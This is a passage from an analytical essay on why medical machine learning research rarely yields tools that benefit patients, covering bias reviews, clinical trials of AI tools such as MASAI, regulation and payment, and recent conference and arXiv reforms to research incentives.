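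The 5% figure is old for this field, and there doesn't seem to be a newer count made in the same way. Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, cited it when introducing MedHELM, a set of tests based on real medical tasks. *Large language models in healthcare* (Ferreira and Rosa, 2026) still describes the evidence as heterogeneous and reports that researchers don't consistently use standard evaluation methods. Neither statement includes the number of recent studies that used patients' records.

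Exam questions are free, come with an answer key and can be used without a hospital's permission. They would appeal to a researcher under pressure to publish, but also to a curious doctor working in their spare time.

### Machine learning and conventional statistics

The reviews give little sign that conventional models are clearly better than machine learning models, as they should be if the rewards of machine learning research were the main cause of weak studies. COVID-PRECISE, the group behind the living review, says that models of every type were prone to bias, from pen-and-paper scores to advanced AI. Andaur Navarro and colleagues note that all 57 machine learning studies in an earlier version of that review were at high risk of bias. The rate for all prognostic entries in the final version was somewhat lower, at 90%, but the two versions cover different papers, and rates this high leave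 little room for a difference to appear.

Researchers criticised the quality of regression models for years before the machine learning boom. Andaur Navarro and colleagues cite reviews of such models from 2012 and 2014. Many of the researchers who built these models probably never considered submitting to NeurIPS. But they also faced pressure to publish, so this is stronger evidence against a special role for machine learning conferences than against a role for career pressure in general.

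*Application of machine learning for lung cancer survival prognostication* (2024) gives more favorable ratings. It covers 12 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, and it rated nine at low risk of bias. However, its criteria were different, and mostly concerned whether both methods had been given the same predictors and otherwise treated alike. The three studies at high risk had given them different predictors. A fair comparison between two models is easier to achieve than a model that is ready for patients, so these ratings don't contradict the PROBAST results. They suggest that the unfair comparisons Isensee and colleagues found in image segmentation are not universal in medical machine learning.

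### Incentives, haste and other causes

None of the reviews by Roberts, Wynants, Andaur Navarro and their colleagues measured incentives. The reviewers did not ask authors why they had started a project, or compare researchers who needed papers for their careers with researchers who didn't, so any conclusion about motives has to be inferred from the pattern of faults they found. Varoquaux and Cheplygina mention the COVID-19 result in a passage on academic incentives, but say only that the growth in research "could be" aligned with those incentives.

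Only three of the 22 papers on diagnosing COVID-19 from X-rays used a custom network, and most used well-known networks off the shelf. The search for new algorithms is therefore a poor explanation for the COVID-19 imaging papers. Many researchers shrank their scans to about 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for photographs. Roberts and colleagues take this as a sign that the existing network, rather than clinical judgement, determined the size. Such choices save time, which suits researchers who want to publish quickly as well as those who want to help quickly in an emergency.

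Wynants and colleagues accept that the early COVID-19 studies were done under severe time constraints, and Roberts and colleagues attribute some of the unsuitable data, including the children's X-rays, to the urgency of the pandemic. But the share of studies at high risk of bias was 87% in the sample from 2018 and 2019, almost the same as the 90% in the living review. The emergency may explain particular mistakes, but it can't be the main reason most prediction studies get poor ratings. The two figures are not fully independent, because several people worked on both reviews, and two of them, Karel Moons and Richard Riley, had helped to develop PROBAST.

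The evidence better supports access to data as a cause. All seven new COVID-19 models at low risk of bias drew at least partly on British patients, although only 9% of the 606 entries used British data alone. The QCovid team had the records of about six million people registered with family doctors, and the ISARIC4C team had those of more than 66,000 hospital patients. British academics also need publications, so national record systems seem a likelier explanation than weaker career pressure. With only seven models, four of them from one study, chance or a few skilled teams could also explain the difference.

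Large datasets did not guarantee good studies. The 13 COVID-19 models for the general population used data from a median of more than 1.6 million people, yet nine were at high risk of bias. Eight of them predicted a different outcome from the one the researchers cared about, such as admission for influenza or another lung infection instead of COVID-19.

Poor statistical skills, or too little time to use them, must account for much of the rest. In the living review, 151 entries (25%) were at low risk of bias in every domain except analysis. Wynants and colleagues say that these researchers had collected adequate data and could have avoided the problems with better statistical analysis. Researchers handled missing data badly in nearly half of all entries, often by dropping every patient with an incomplete record. A statistician on the team could easily have prevented this.

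Roberts and colleagues put more weight on clinical partners, and four of their ten reviewers had a clinical background. A radiologist would probably have noticed that the control patients were toddlers. None of the three reviews counted how many papers had a clinician as an author, so the effect of including clinicians is a matter of judgement. Clinicians would also help more with choosing patients and outcomes than with the analysis, where most of the high ratings arose.

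The number of new models is the finding that best fits the complaint about incentives. Wynants and colleagues describe "hundreds of similar models" and very few independent studies that compared them on the same patients. Updating an existing model takes less data than building a new one and generally gives more reliable predictions, but it makes a less impressive paper. During the pandemic, teams may also have duplicated one another's work because they were responding to the same emergency and did not know what the others were doing. The pandemic does not explain why only 19 of 152 studies from 2018 and 2019 tested their new model on outside data. The other teams may have had no second hospital willing to share its records, or they may have found that journals would accept the paper without an outside test.

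## Clinical trials, tools in use and other causes of the gap

A prediction model can meet every criterion in PROBAST and still make no difference to patients. Researchers test whether a model affects patients through randomised trials, in which chance decides which patients, doctors or clinics get the new tool. Few machine learning tools have been tested this way, partly for reasons that have little to do with how academics publish.

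### Papers and trials

*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) searched for trials published between January 2018 and November 2023 in which an AI tool influenced patients' care. It excluded tools based on logistic regression and other simple linear formulas. It found 86 trials, 63 of them published from the start of 2021 onward. Those 63 averaged about 22 a year.

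Papers are far more common than trials, although the total depends on how one searches. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* reports that 28,180 articles on PubMed, the main index of medical research, matched "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence" in 2024. A language model classed only 1,693 of them (6%) as mature research. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) uses a narrower count and reports 5,477 medical AI publications in 2025. At 22 trials a year, that is one trial for about every 1,300 papers on the broad count and one for about every 250 on the narrow count. These ratios combine figures from different years, and trials have become more common since 2023. But even with five times as many trials, there would be only one for every 256 papers on the broad count.

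No later review directly extends Han's count. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) searched up to January 2026 but included only 54 trials, because it used different rules and left out studies done entirely in radiology departments. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) found 31 trials in heart care alone, seven of them only when the search was repeated after ten months. Testing on real patients is growing fast from a low base. In medical imaging, Stanford HAI counted 160 papers on prospective trials in 2021, 417 in 2024 and 536 in 2025. A prospective trial tests a tool on new patients instead of old records, but it need not be randomised.

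A low ratio of trials to papers doesn't by itself show waste. Many of the 28,180 papers propose no tool, and several of the others may contribute to the same one. If 200 papers each improve some part of a program for reading mammograms, and one trial then shows that the program works, the ratio is 1 in 200 but the research was worth doing. Trials also come years after the papers that lead to them. Better signs of waste would be papers that nobody builds on, such as those on the hundreds of near-identical COVID-19 models, and promising tools that nobody tests.

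### What the trials measured

Han and colleagues sorted the trials by their main measure. A result in the table is favourable if the tool led to a significant improvement or, in five trials designed to test this, was about as good as the alternative.

| Main measure | Trials | Favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic yield or accuracy | 46 | 35 (76%) |
| Management of care | 18 | 17 (94%) |
| Patients' behaviour and symptoms | 15 | 12 (80%) |
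| Doctors' decisions | 7 | 6 (86%) |
| All | 86 | 70 (81%) |

At most 33 of the 86 trials (38%) had a main measure close to patients' health or care. That count is generous because the category for management of care includes how long patients' blood sugar stayed within a target range, which matters to someone with diabetes but is not the same as avoiding a heart attack. Another trial measured pain after surgery, and less pain is clearly a clinical benefit.

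These trials do not show AI tools doing worse on measures that matter more to patients than on diagnostic accuracy. Results were favourable in 88% of the 33 trials with measures closer to patients and in 76% of those that measured diagnosis, a difference small enough to be chance. The high success rate is a reason for caution, and Han and colleagues think that trials with disappointing results probably went unpublished. Most of the trials took place at a single centre, and the median trial had 359 patients. Of the 52 trials that reported how long the work took, 18 found that it was quicker with AI and 13 found that it took longer.

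The newer reviews report slightly lower success rates. Ceccarelli and colleagues classed 40 of the 54 trials they reviewed (74%) as positive. In 12 of the 54, the comparison group got no treatment or was on a waiting list, so the chatbot only had to do better than no treatment. No two trials tested the same system in the same clinical setting. Academics get little credit for repeating someone else's trial, but companies also have little reason to test a rival's product.

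Of the 31 heart-care trials that Ong and colleagues reviewed, 22 (71%) found a significant benefit, mostly on intermediate steps such as the time needed to take or read a scan. In pooled trials of software that helps doctors interpret images, patients in the AI groups had about a quarter fewer heart attacks, strokes and similar events. However, the certainty of all the review's pooled results was low or very low. In by far the largest trial, British clinics received AI stethoscopes and staff were trained to use them. That trial covered more than 1.5 million people, 92% of everyone in the review, and found no significant change in new diagnoses of heart failure.

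### Devices that US regulators have cleared

By December 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,357 medical devices that use AI, about three-quarters of them for radiology. Most took a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a new clinical trial. Stanford HAI cites an analysis by Singh and colleagues of the 1,016 devices authorised by the end of 2024. Of those with any clinical study behind them, only 2.4% had data from a randomised trial, so the share among all authorised devices must be lower.

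Academic rewards can't explain much of this, since nearly all the applicants are companies and the FDA rarely asks them for a trial. Not every device needs a trial, either. Han and colleagues point out that a radiologist can read the same scans with and without the software, which compares the two methods on the same patients. That is impossible in a colonoscopy, because the doctor removes the polyps on the first pass. This helps explain why 37 of the 86 trials were in gastroenterology, although radiology dominates both the research papers and the authorised devices.

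Tools launched on weak evidence can perform poorly in use. Han and colleagues cite a widely used program for predicting sepsis that performed much worse in practice than its developer had reported and gave staff a large number of false alarms. Stanford HAI describes two large deployments of other sepsis programs in which hospitals reported fewer deaths. But hospitals change many things at once when they introduce a sepsis program, so it is hard to tell without a comparison group whether the software reduced deaths.

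### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest successful trial completed is MASAI, which tested AI in the Swedish breast screening programme. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the AI group, ScreenPoint Medical's Transpara software gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious areas for them.

The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods between April 2021 and December 2022. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that radiologists in the AI group found 29% more cancers with 44% less reading work. To learn what screening had missed, the researchers then waited two years and counted *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a normal mammogram and before the next scheduled one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported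 mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results. The first row of the table is calculated from the other figures.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

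The researchers decided in advance to count AI as no worse than standard reading if they could rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher, so AI met that standard. But the fall is not statistically significant. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 41% of the time. Femtech Insider's headline, *ScreenPoint Medical’s Breast AI Reduced Interval Cancers by 12% in Landmark Trial*, is therefore stronger than the evidence. The trial does show that Swedish clinics can save almost half of the reading work without a large increase in missed cancers, which matters where breast radiologists are scarce.

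The benefit of the additional diagnoses is less clear. Radiologists using AI found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared during the next two years. Some of the other 65 would probably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat. Others may have grown too slowly to ever cause harm, in which case those women had treatment they didn't need. Estimating how many cancers fall into each group would take longer follow-up, and the published results do not include deaths.

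Many Swedish regions are already adopting the method, and bigger studies have followed. The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026) reports that Britain has begun recruiting for the EDITH trial, which will invite nearly 700,000 women. A newly published trial, ScreenTrustMRI, used AI to pick out women who had a normal mammogram but a high risk of cancer. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports that the rate of "early detection failure" among those who also had an MRI scan was less than a fifth of the rate among those who did not. This is good evidence for scanning these women, but because AI selected both groups, the trial can't show that AI selects women better than another method would.

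### Chest X-rays for tuberculosis

Tuberculosis programmes use AI for a different reason. Many of the places with the most cases have few people trained to read X-rays. The software gives each chest X-ray a score, and anyone who scores above a chosen threshold gives a sputum sample for a laboratory test. Since 2021, the World Health Organization (WHO) has recommended that health workers may use software in place of human readers for people aged 15 and over in populations where WHO advises screening (WHO, 2021). The recommendation is conditional and is based on low-certainty evidence. WHO kept it in a 2025 guideline.

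The original advice relied on the accuracy of three products. WHO has since approved six, according to *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), republished by the European HIV patients' group EATG. In *Analysis of tuberculosis prevalence surveys in Africa*, three leading products, CAD4TB, qXR and Lunit INSIGHT, had a sensitivity of 86–91%, meaning they flagged about nine in ten people who had the disease. This is at least as high as general physicians' sensitivity. The programs can also run offline on a local computer.

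Accuracy figures of this kind are less certain than they seem. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, a study of screening in Uganda, explains that researchers seldom have laboratory results for people with low X-ray scores. Suppose 100 of 10,000 people screened have tuberculosis, and the software flags 90 of them. If only flagged people give sputum samples, the other ten cases go unrecorded, and the software appears to have found every case.

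The choice of threshold can matter as much as the software. In the same invented population, a low threshold might flag 90 people with the disease and 2,970 without it, or 34 laboratory tests for each case found. A higher threshold might flag 80 with the disease and 1,485 without it, or about 20 tests per case. A district with supplies for 1,600 tests has to use the higher threshold, even though it misses ten more patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) therefore treats the threshold as a decision for each programme, which should check it against local patients and again after software updates.

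Few studies have followed patients through to treatment and cure. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* describes the evidence on these outcomes as limited, and notes that better detection helps only if the clinic can confirm the diagnosis and start treatment. Software is also only part of the reason screening has widened. WHO lists portable digital X-ray machines alongside it among the advances of the past decade. Tuberculosis software has thus been successfully adopted and probably helps find cases, but there is less proof that it benefits patients than its official backing might suggest.

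### Where the methods came from

Transpara and the current tuberculosis programs are based on convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters over an image to pick out edges and textures and combine these into larger shapes. Yann LeCun and colleagues trained such a network to read handwritten postcodes in 1989. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered a much larger one in a competition to classify everyday photographs, won by a wide margin, and presented it at NeurIPS. Neither project was about medicine, and both were the kind of research that machine learning conferences are said to favour, with a new method and a better score on a benchmark.

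This history supports Lawrence's defence of a division of labour between people who build engines and people who build cars. If reviewers in 2012 had insisted on usefulness to patients, they might have rejected the method behind both successes. But the basic design's breakthrough was almost a decade old when MASAI began, and the trial's main innovation was a rule about how many radiologists read each image. Conferences had published thousands of variations on these networks in the meantime. It is hard to say how many ended up in a product, because companies don't publish their full designs.

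Companies also did much of the remaining work. They developed 47 of the 86 tools in Han and colleagues' review, and universities developed 35. In the MASAI trial, a company supplied the software, and Swedish public bodies and cancer charities paid for the trial. The health service contributed an organised screening programme with standard images and a reliable way of finding out who later developed cancer.

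### Forecasting deaths from COVID-19

COVID-19 forecasting tested whether complicated public health models are better than simple ones. From April 2020, the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly predictions from more than 90 research groups. Estee Cramer, Evan Ray and colleagues (2022) compared 27 models in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality in the United States*. They used a deliberately simple baseline. If 700 people had died in a state last week, it predicted 700 deaths for each coming week, with a margin of error based on past changes.

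A third of the models failed to beat this baseline. The most consistently accurate forecasts came from an ensemble, which combined the groups' predictions into one. For much of the period it used the median, so if three models predicted 500, 700 and 1,300 deaths, the ensemble would predict 700. The median prevents one extreme forecast from ruining the result, and it requires no new algorithm.

The design avoided two of the problems found in medical benchmarks. Test data could not leak into the models because the deaths had not happened yet, and the organisers, rather than each model's developers, chose the baseline. The ensemble also suggests that building many similar models is not always wasteful, because it needed models whose errors differed. However, many of the models were conventional simulations of disease spread, so the result is only partly about machine learning.

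*Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Velma Lopez and colleagues, 2024) examined forecasts of cases instead of deaths. During the growth phases of the big waves, when hospitals most needed a warning, ranges that should have contained the true number 95% of the time did so less than half the time. More accurate forecasts in quiet periods may have had little effect on anyone's care, but neither study measured that.

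### Problems in medicine and its data

Alex John London, an ethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Artificial intelligence in medicine* (2022) that structural problems in health care affect the data researchers use to build models, the places where hospitals use those models, and the incentives of developers. The point about incentives overlaps with the complaint about publishing, but the problems with data and places of use would remain if every conference changed its rules.

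Participants in the ML4H roundtables, Adibi and colleagues report, said that doctors order MRI scans mostly for patients they already suspect of having a disease, so archived scans don't represent everyone who might benefit from a model. They also said that hospital systems record events out of order and with imprecise times, so a model meant to give early warning may learn from information that a doctor would not yet have had.

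If poor data is the main obstacle, useful tools should appear wherever records are good, even though academics there need papers as much as academics elsewhere. Sweden's screening programme fits that prediction, as do the British records behind the best COVID-19 models. Tuberculosis software fits it less well, because it spread in countries with patchy records. Its task may have been easier, since the program needs only an X-ray and a laboratory test shows clearly whether the patient has the disease.

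### Payment, regulation and hospital software

*Why AI Is Good for Our Health but May Hurt Our Wallets* (Jain, Cheatham and colleagues, 2024) attributes the gap to the way the United States regulates and pays for AI. The FDA examines whether a tool works, but not whether it improves care enough to justify its price. Hospitals must usually buy these tools from a technology budget already committed to records systems, equipment and salaries. The paper cites a study of four years of insurance claims in which only two AI devices, one for coronary artery disease and one for diabetic eye disease, had passed 10,000 claims, although the FDA had cleared more than 500 at the time.

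That figure understates use, because hospitals often pay for software without billing an insurer for each patient. Cheatham also works for a venture capital firm, which has an interest in how insurers pay for AI. But the argument predicts that tools should spread when they save or earn money for the buyer, regardless of how good the clinical evidence is, and publication incentives don't predict this.

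AI scribes, which write up a doctor's notes from a recording of the visit, match this prediction. Stanford HAI reports that they were the most widely adopted clinical AI in 2025, reaching 63% of the hospitals that use records software from Epic, a large American supplier. At Northwestern Medicine, doctors who used a scribe in more than half of their visits saw about 11 more patients a month, and the hospital reported a return of 112% on its spending. Most of these figures come from the hospitals themselves. The figures suggest that hospitals can adopt AI quickly when it pays, and that resistance to new technology isn't the only reason for slow uptake elsewhere.

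The two explanations also differ in where the obstacle lies. If payment is the problem, well-tested tools should go unused, and uptake should jump when an insurer starts to cover them. If publication incentives are the problem, few academic models should get as far as thorough testing, even in countries where a public health service would use them. Both explanations can be true. Regulators have authorised 1,357 devices, so many products do clear regulation, but the small number of models with external validation shows that many others stop long before that.

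If old hospital software contributed to the gap, the same product would succeed in some hospitals and fail in others, depending on the systems already installed. Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, thinks this obstacle is small in breast screening and describes adoption as simply adding a program to existing systems. Mammograms are already digital and arrive in a standard form. A program that needs blood results, drug records and nurses' notes at once is much harder to install.

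### Liability and the cost of trials

There is less evidence on liability, meaning who has to pay when a tool contributes to a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence Challenges in the Healthcare Industry* reviewed 47 studies and found legal issues listed as an obstacle in 17% of them, technical problems in about 30%, and difficulty getting people to adopt the technology in 26%. These percentages show how often researchers mention a problem, which is a poor guide to how much it matters. If fear of lawsuits were important, tools that advise a doctor should spread faster than tools that act alone. Of the 86 trials in Han and colleagues' review, 58 compared doctors who had AI help with doctors who did not, and only eight compared AI with doctors. That fits the prediction, but cautious doctors would prefer assistance even if nobody could sue them. Comparing the same tool under different liability laws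 would be more informative.

The cost of trials is easier to illustrate, because rare outcomes require enormous numbers of patients. To have an 80% chance of confirming a fall in interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, a trial would need roughly

7.85 × (0.00176 + 0.00155) / (0.00176 − 0.00155)² = 589,000

women in each group, where 7.85 is the standard multiplier for that level of certainty. The total is more than eleven times the size of MASAI and well above the number whom EDITH will invite. A colonoscopy trial can be far smaller because polyps are common and the doctor finds them the same day. If cost is the main barrier, trials should cluster where outcomes are quick and frequent, which is what Han and colleagues found. Universities and companies should also be affected alike, whereas a barrier created by academic careers should hold back universities more.

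### Separating incentives from the rest

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Clinical impact and quality of randomized controlled trials*, reviewed 65 trials of conventional statistical and AI-based prediction tools, and described the earlier evidence of clinical impact as limited for both kinds. If a preference for new algorithms were the main reason so few tools are shown to help patients, the conventional ones should have a much better record. The comparison doesn't rule out a general pressure to publish, which affects both groups.

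Universities publish a great deal of medical AI research but supplied only 41% of the tools in Han and colleagues' trials. Career incentives may differ between universities and companies, but companies also have more money for trials and a product to sell, so the difference can't be attributed to career incentives alone.

Even a perfect comparison would not yield a single figure for how much of the gap is due to incentives, because the success rates at each stage multiply together. Suppose that researchers build 1,000 models, 5% get a proper external validation, 20% of those go to trial, and hospitals buy 20% of the tools tested. Two tools reach patients. If better academic rewards doubled the validation rate, four would. Cheaper trials or better payment would have the same effect if they doubled one of the other two rates, and doubling all three would raise the number to 16. The effect of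 changing what conferences and universities reward therefore depends on how many good tools the health system can test and is willing to buy.

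## Attempts to change what is rewarded

Conferences, journals and employers have begun to change their rules, in several cases only since 2025. Each reform is a rough test of the complaint about incentives. If reviewers' preference for new methods has kept applied research out, criteria written for applied work should let more of it in. If researchers write too many papers because employers count them, a limit on submissions should change what they write, unless they can get around it. Few of these reforms have produced figures yet, but their designs can be compared with the problems they are meant to fix.

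### A label for applied papers

In 2026, NeurIPS began asking main-track authors to label each paper with one of five contribution types: General, Theory, Use-Inspired, Concept & Feasibility or Negative Results. Authors can't change the type after they submit. Reviewers use the same form for all five types, but get different guidance on how to apply it to each.

A Use-Inspired paper has to start from a need that people outside the NeurIPS community already have. Authors may not invent a use to justify an interesting method, and their data, methods and measures should suit that need. If they propose a new method, they should compare it with whatever people commonly use instead of machine learning. In a hospital, that might be a risk score that nurses add up by hand.

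The guidance answers, almost point by point, the four objections that Rolnick and colleagues say reviewers raise against applied work.

| Common objection | Guidance for Use-Inspired papers |
|---|---|
| No results on standard benchmarks | Expect real-world datasets from outside the common benchmarks, and encourage them if the use justifies them |
| Too narrow | Count impact on an important use as well as impact on the field |
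| Method too simple | New ideas that are simple to apply may be especially valuable |
| Method not new | A new combination of existing methods, or a new way of framing a problem, can be original |

One condition still favours methods research. A Use-Inspired paper should offer insights that guide the development of methods, so authors who apply an existing method in a new setting have to analyse why it works or fails there. The student who finds that a published pneumothorax model fails at a second hospital could meet this condition by showing that the model had learned to spot chest drains, and her paper would be better for it. If the model worked just as well at the second hospital, a hospital deciding whether to buy it would want to know, but a methods researcher would learn little. The Use-Inspired type is therefore least likely to help successful external validations.

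NeurIPS's examples for authors don't make clear where medical work belongs. Its two Use-Inspired examples are about estimating forest height and imitating a climate model. The health example is the study by Gu and colleagues that tested language models on altered medical questions. NeurIPS describes that study as use-inspired and negative, but recommends the separate Evaluations & Datasets Track for it because its main focus is evaluation. A study that only tests an existing model on new patients might belong there too.

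NeurIPS doesn't seem to have published the number of submissions or acceptances for each type of paper. Those figures would be useful but hard to interpret, because authors choose their own label. If reviewers accepted 30% of Use-Inspired papers and 25% of the rest, the label might have helped, or the Use-Inspired papers might have been better. To separate these explanations, organisers could, with the authors' consent, give the same applied papers to two sets of reviewers and show only one set the Use-Inspired guidance. ICML's experiment on AI assistance showed that a large conference can randomly assign reviewing rules.

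A new category also doesn't guarantee more places. When NeurIPS (2025) opened a track for position papers, it accepted 40 of the 496 it considered, or about 8%, a third of the main track's rate. The organisers kept the number low to give each accepted author more attention. Use-Inspired papers are in the main track, so no rule requires a lower acceptance rate for them.

### Three other ways to judge applications

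ICML uses its ordinary review form for application papers. In its 2026 instructions, it asks reviewers to be open-minded about originality, which can come from a real-world application of machine learning. It also asks them to consider whether a modest or domain-specific improvement could still be useful in practice.

The scale for the overall recommendation is less accommodating. A 5, or "accept", is for papers with "high impact on at least one sub-area of AI", and even a weak accept is for papers that advance one. A study that changed how emergency departments treat collapsed lungs but taught AI researchers nothing would not clearly qualify for either rating. Reviewers may interpret "sub-area of AI" broadly enough to include medical AI, but a reviewer who wants to reject the paper as "an application" can cite the definition.

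KDD, a large data mining conference, has a separate Applied Data Science track for systems, often already in use, that solve practical problems. The track gives credit for deployment, which the NeurIPS and ICML criteria don't require, but it also favours researchers who control a place to deploy their work. An engineer at an online shop can try a new ranking program on customers within weeks, whereas a doctoral student needs a hospital's agreement before her model can influence patient care.

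*Machine Learning for Science and Society*, by Rudin and Wagstaff, describes the strictest criteria, which were used for a journal's special issue. Rudin and Wagstaff told reviewers to look for "actual, measurable impact" and not to count potential impact mentioned as motivation. They did not want papers that only reported performance on a test set. Reviewers scored realised and potential impact separately from 0 to 10, and had to say whether experts in the field were using the system. Papers could use an existing method if they applied it in a new way.

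The special issue's guidelines were a direct attempt to reward the interpretation that Wagstaff had found missing from ICML papers. Their criteria would also exclude most medical machine learning, including careful work. A student with a well-validated pneumothorax model but no hospital partner could show only potential impact. Conferences that adopted these criteria would probably publish far fewer papers, and authors would have an incentive to exaggerate how much people use their tools. The guidelines alone aren't evidence of whether the special issue led anyone to choose a different project.

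### Credit for work that doesn't beat a record

Reviewers for *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal that opened in 2022, mainly judge whether the evidence supports a paper's claims and whether some of the journal's readers would be interested. They aren't allowed to reject a paper because its method isn't new enough or doesn't set a record. A paper that tests an old model on new patients could therefore be accepted if the test was done well and the results support the paper's claims.

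A journal with these rules can change careers only if employers value its papers. Conferences have helped by letting TMLR authors present their work. NeurIPS accepted 88 journal papers for presentation at its 2026 conference, 64 of them from TMLR (NeurIPS, 2026). This is still a small route, since the main track accepted thousands of papers the year before. If trying to set records on benchmarks leads researchers to inflate their claims, TMLR papers should contain fewer inflated claims than conference papers on the same benchmarks. Researchers could check this with the method that Christodoulou and colleagues used on MICCAI papers, although careful authors may prefer TMLR, which could also produce a difference.

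The Negative Results paper type at NeurIPS is for surprising results that matter to many people, though authors don't need to offer a solution. Because it requires surprise, its purpose is narrower than remedying selective publication. The examples on the NeurIPS blog include a proof that several definitions of fairness can't all hold at once and a 2016 experiment that overturned a common explanation of why neural networks work on new data. Both became famous, and neither is about an ordinary method that failed to beat competing methods.

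In *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (2024), Karl, Kemeter and colleagues distinguish new methods that don't beat the state of the art from existing methods that do worse than expected. They argue that papers on the existing methods' failures already have a better chance of publication. Results on unsuccessful new methods mostly go unpublished, so other groups waste time and computing power on the same ideas. Karl and colleagues admit that they have had papers rejected for lacking competitive results.

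In the earlier example of 20 equally good methods, a reader who could see the 19 scores below the record would realise that the record was probably luck. But none of those 19 results is surprising, so none would qualify for the Negative Results type. NeurIPS has a practical reason for this high standard, since it could not review 19 such papers for every record-setting one. A public table where researchers log every attempt on a benchmark would give readers the same information with less reviewing, but researchers would get little credit for contributing.

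Replication has gained some status too. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, in which researchers retest published results, began in 2018 and became an official NeurIPS track in 2026. *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, compared with thousands of new results at the same conference. In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, even replication on a far larger scale did not stop the decline in rigour.

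### Limits on the number of submissions

ICLR has tried to directly reduce the number of papers it receives. For its 2027 conference, nobody may be an author of more than 20 submissions. Each person may also submit only one paper that has no author qualified to review for the conference, which generally means that none of its authors has published at a major AI conference.

ICLR's chairs say the 20-paper limit is meant to discourage people from flooding the conference with weak papers and to stop experienced researchers from lending their names to many newcomers' papers to get them past the second rule. The chairs don't consider 20 a reasonable number and say they could have defended a much lower one. They didn't go lower because a strict limit announced at short notice could have harmed junior researchers in large groups, who often can't control which papers their supervisor expects to be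 on.

The second rule addresses the shortage of reviewers. Papers without a qualified author take up reviewing time without supplying any. The chairs accept that the rule has drawbacks. It may restrict established researchers from other fields whose publications don't count towards qualification, and students whose good papers got poor reviews in earlier rounds. It also gives qualified reviewers a chance to trade "gift authorships", meaning credit on papers they didn't contribute to.

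A physician with fifty articles in medical journals and none at an AI conference counts as new under this rule. If she works with a qualified computer scientist, the rule doesn't affect her. If she works with a hospital statistician who has also never published at such a conference, they can submit only one paper together and must send any second one elsewhere. The direct burden is probably small, because few clinicians want to submit two ICLR papers in a year. The indirect burden could be larger, because hospital teams become more dependent on a machine learning partner, who may improve the work but may also steer it towards a new method.

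Zhong (2026), in *Want Better ML Reviews?*, argues that caps on submissions per author will mostly shorten author lists. At ICLR 2025, the busiest author was on 42 submissions and the 25th busiest on 21, so only a few dozen people were above 20. No one was first author on more than seven submissions, so most of these people can't have led all that work. A professor with 30 papers could take her name off ten of them, and the conference would still receive all 30. Zhong acknowledges having no direct evidence that people do this. Comparing author lists from before and after the limit could provide some, for instance if many prolific authors stopped at exactly 20.

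The limits don't appear to have had a large effect so far. Submissions to ICLR 2027 reportedly tripled with the limits in place, though they might have risen further without them. ICLR has promised to share data on the outcome.

### A cap on preprints

On 1 October 2026, the preprint archive arXiv began limiting how often everyone could submit, initially to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv works out what to expect from authors who use advanced AI tools. The number of papers arXiv received had nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and the September 2026 papers had generated almost 9,000 support requests.

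*Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026) reports that arXiv received 42,152 papers in October, the first month of the cap. That was another record, and 4.4% more than in September. Submissions had doubled in two years, an average rise of a little under 3% a month, so the cap caused no visible slowdown. However, a single month is weak evidence, because October is a day longer than September and a conference deadline can move thousands of papers from one month to another.

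The cap applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to its other authors, which may explain part of the result. The blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns. Five co-authors who each submit two papers a month can post 120 a year. The cap can stop one person from posting dozens of AI-written papers, but it has little effect on a normal research group.

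### What a stricter limit would do

Arbuzov and colleagues added authors to their simulation of peer review to estimate what such limits achieve. Each simulated author has an ability that partly predicts the quality of their papers, and the conference runs for three rounds so that some authors gain a past acceptance. They compared ICLR's new-author rule with two stricter rules they devised. The "strict rule" requires every paper to have an author with a past acceptance, and the "self-limit" has each lead author submit only the two papers they consider their best.

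| Limit | Papers blocked | Reviewing hours saved | Best 3% of papers accepted | Blocked papers led by the newest authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 91% | n/a |
| ICLR's new-author rule | 3.6% | about 4% | 89% | 76% |
| Strict rule | 10% | 10% | 84% | 68% |
| Self-limit of two | 24% | 24% | 89% | 29% |

The newest authors make up 29% of all authors in the model, so rules based on past acceptance affect them far more than others. The papers these rules block are about as good as the ones they allow, because reviewing is so noisy that a past acceptance is weak evidence of ability. Authors who have one are better than the rest by only about a tenth of a standard deviation. The self-limit does improve average quality, since authors drop their weaker papers, but it also removes about 6% of the best papers before review.

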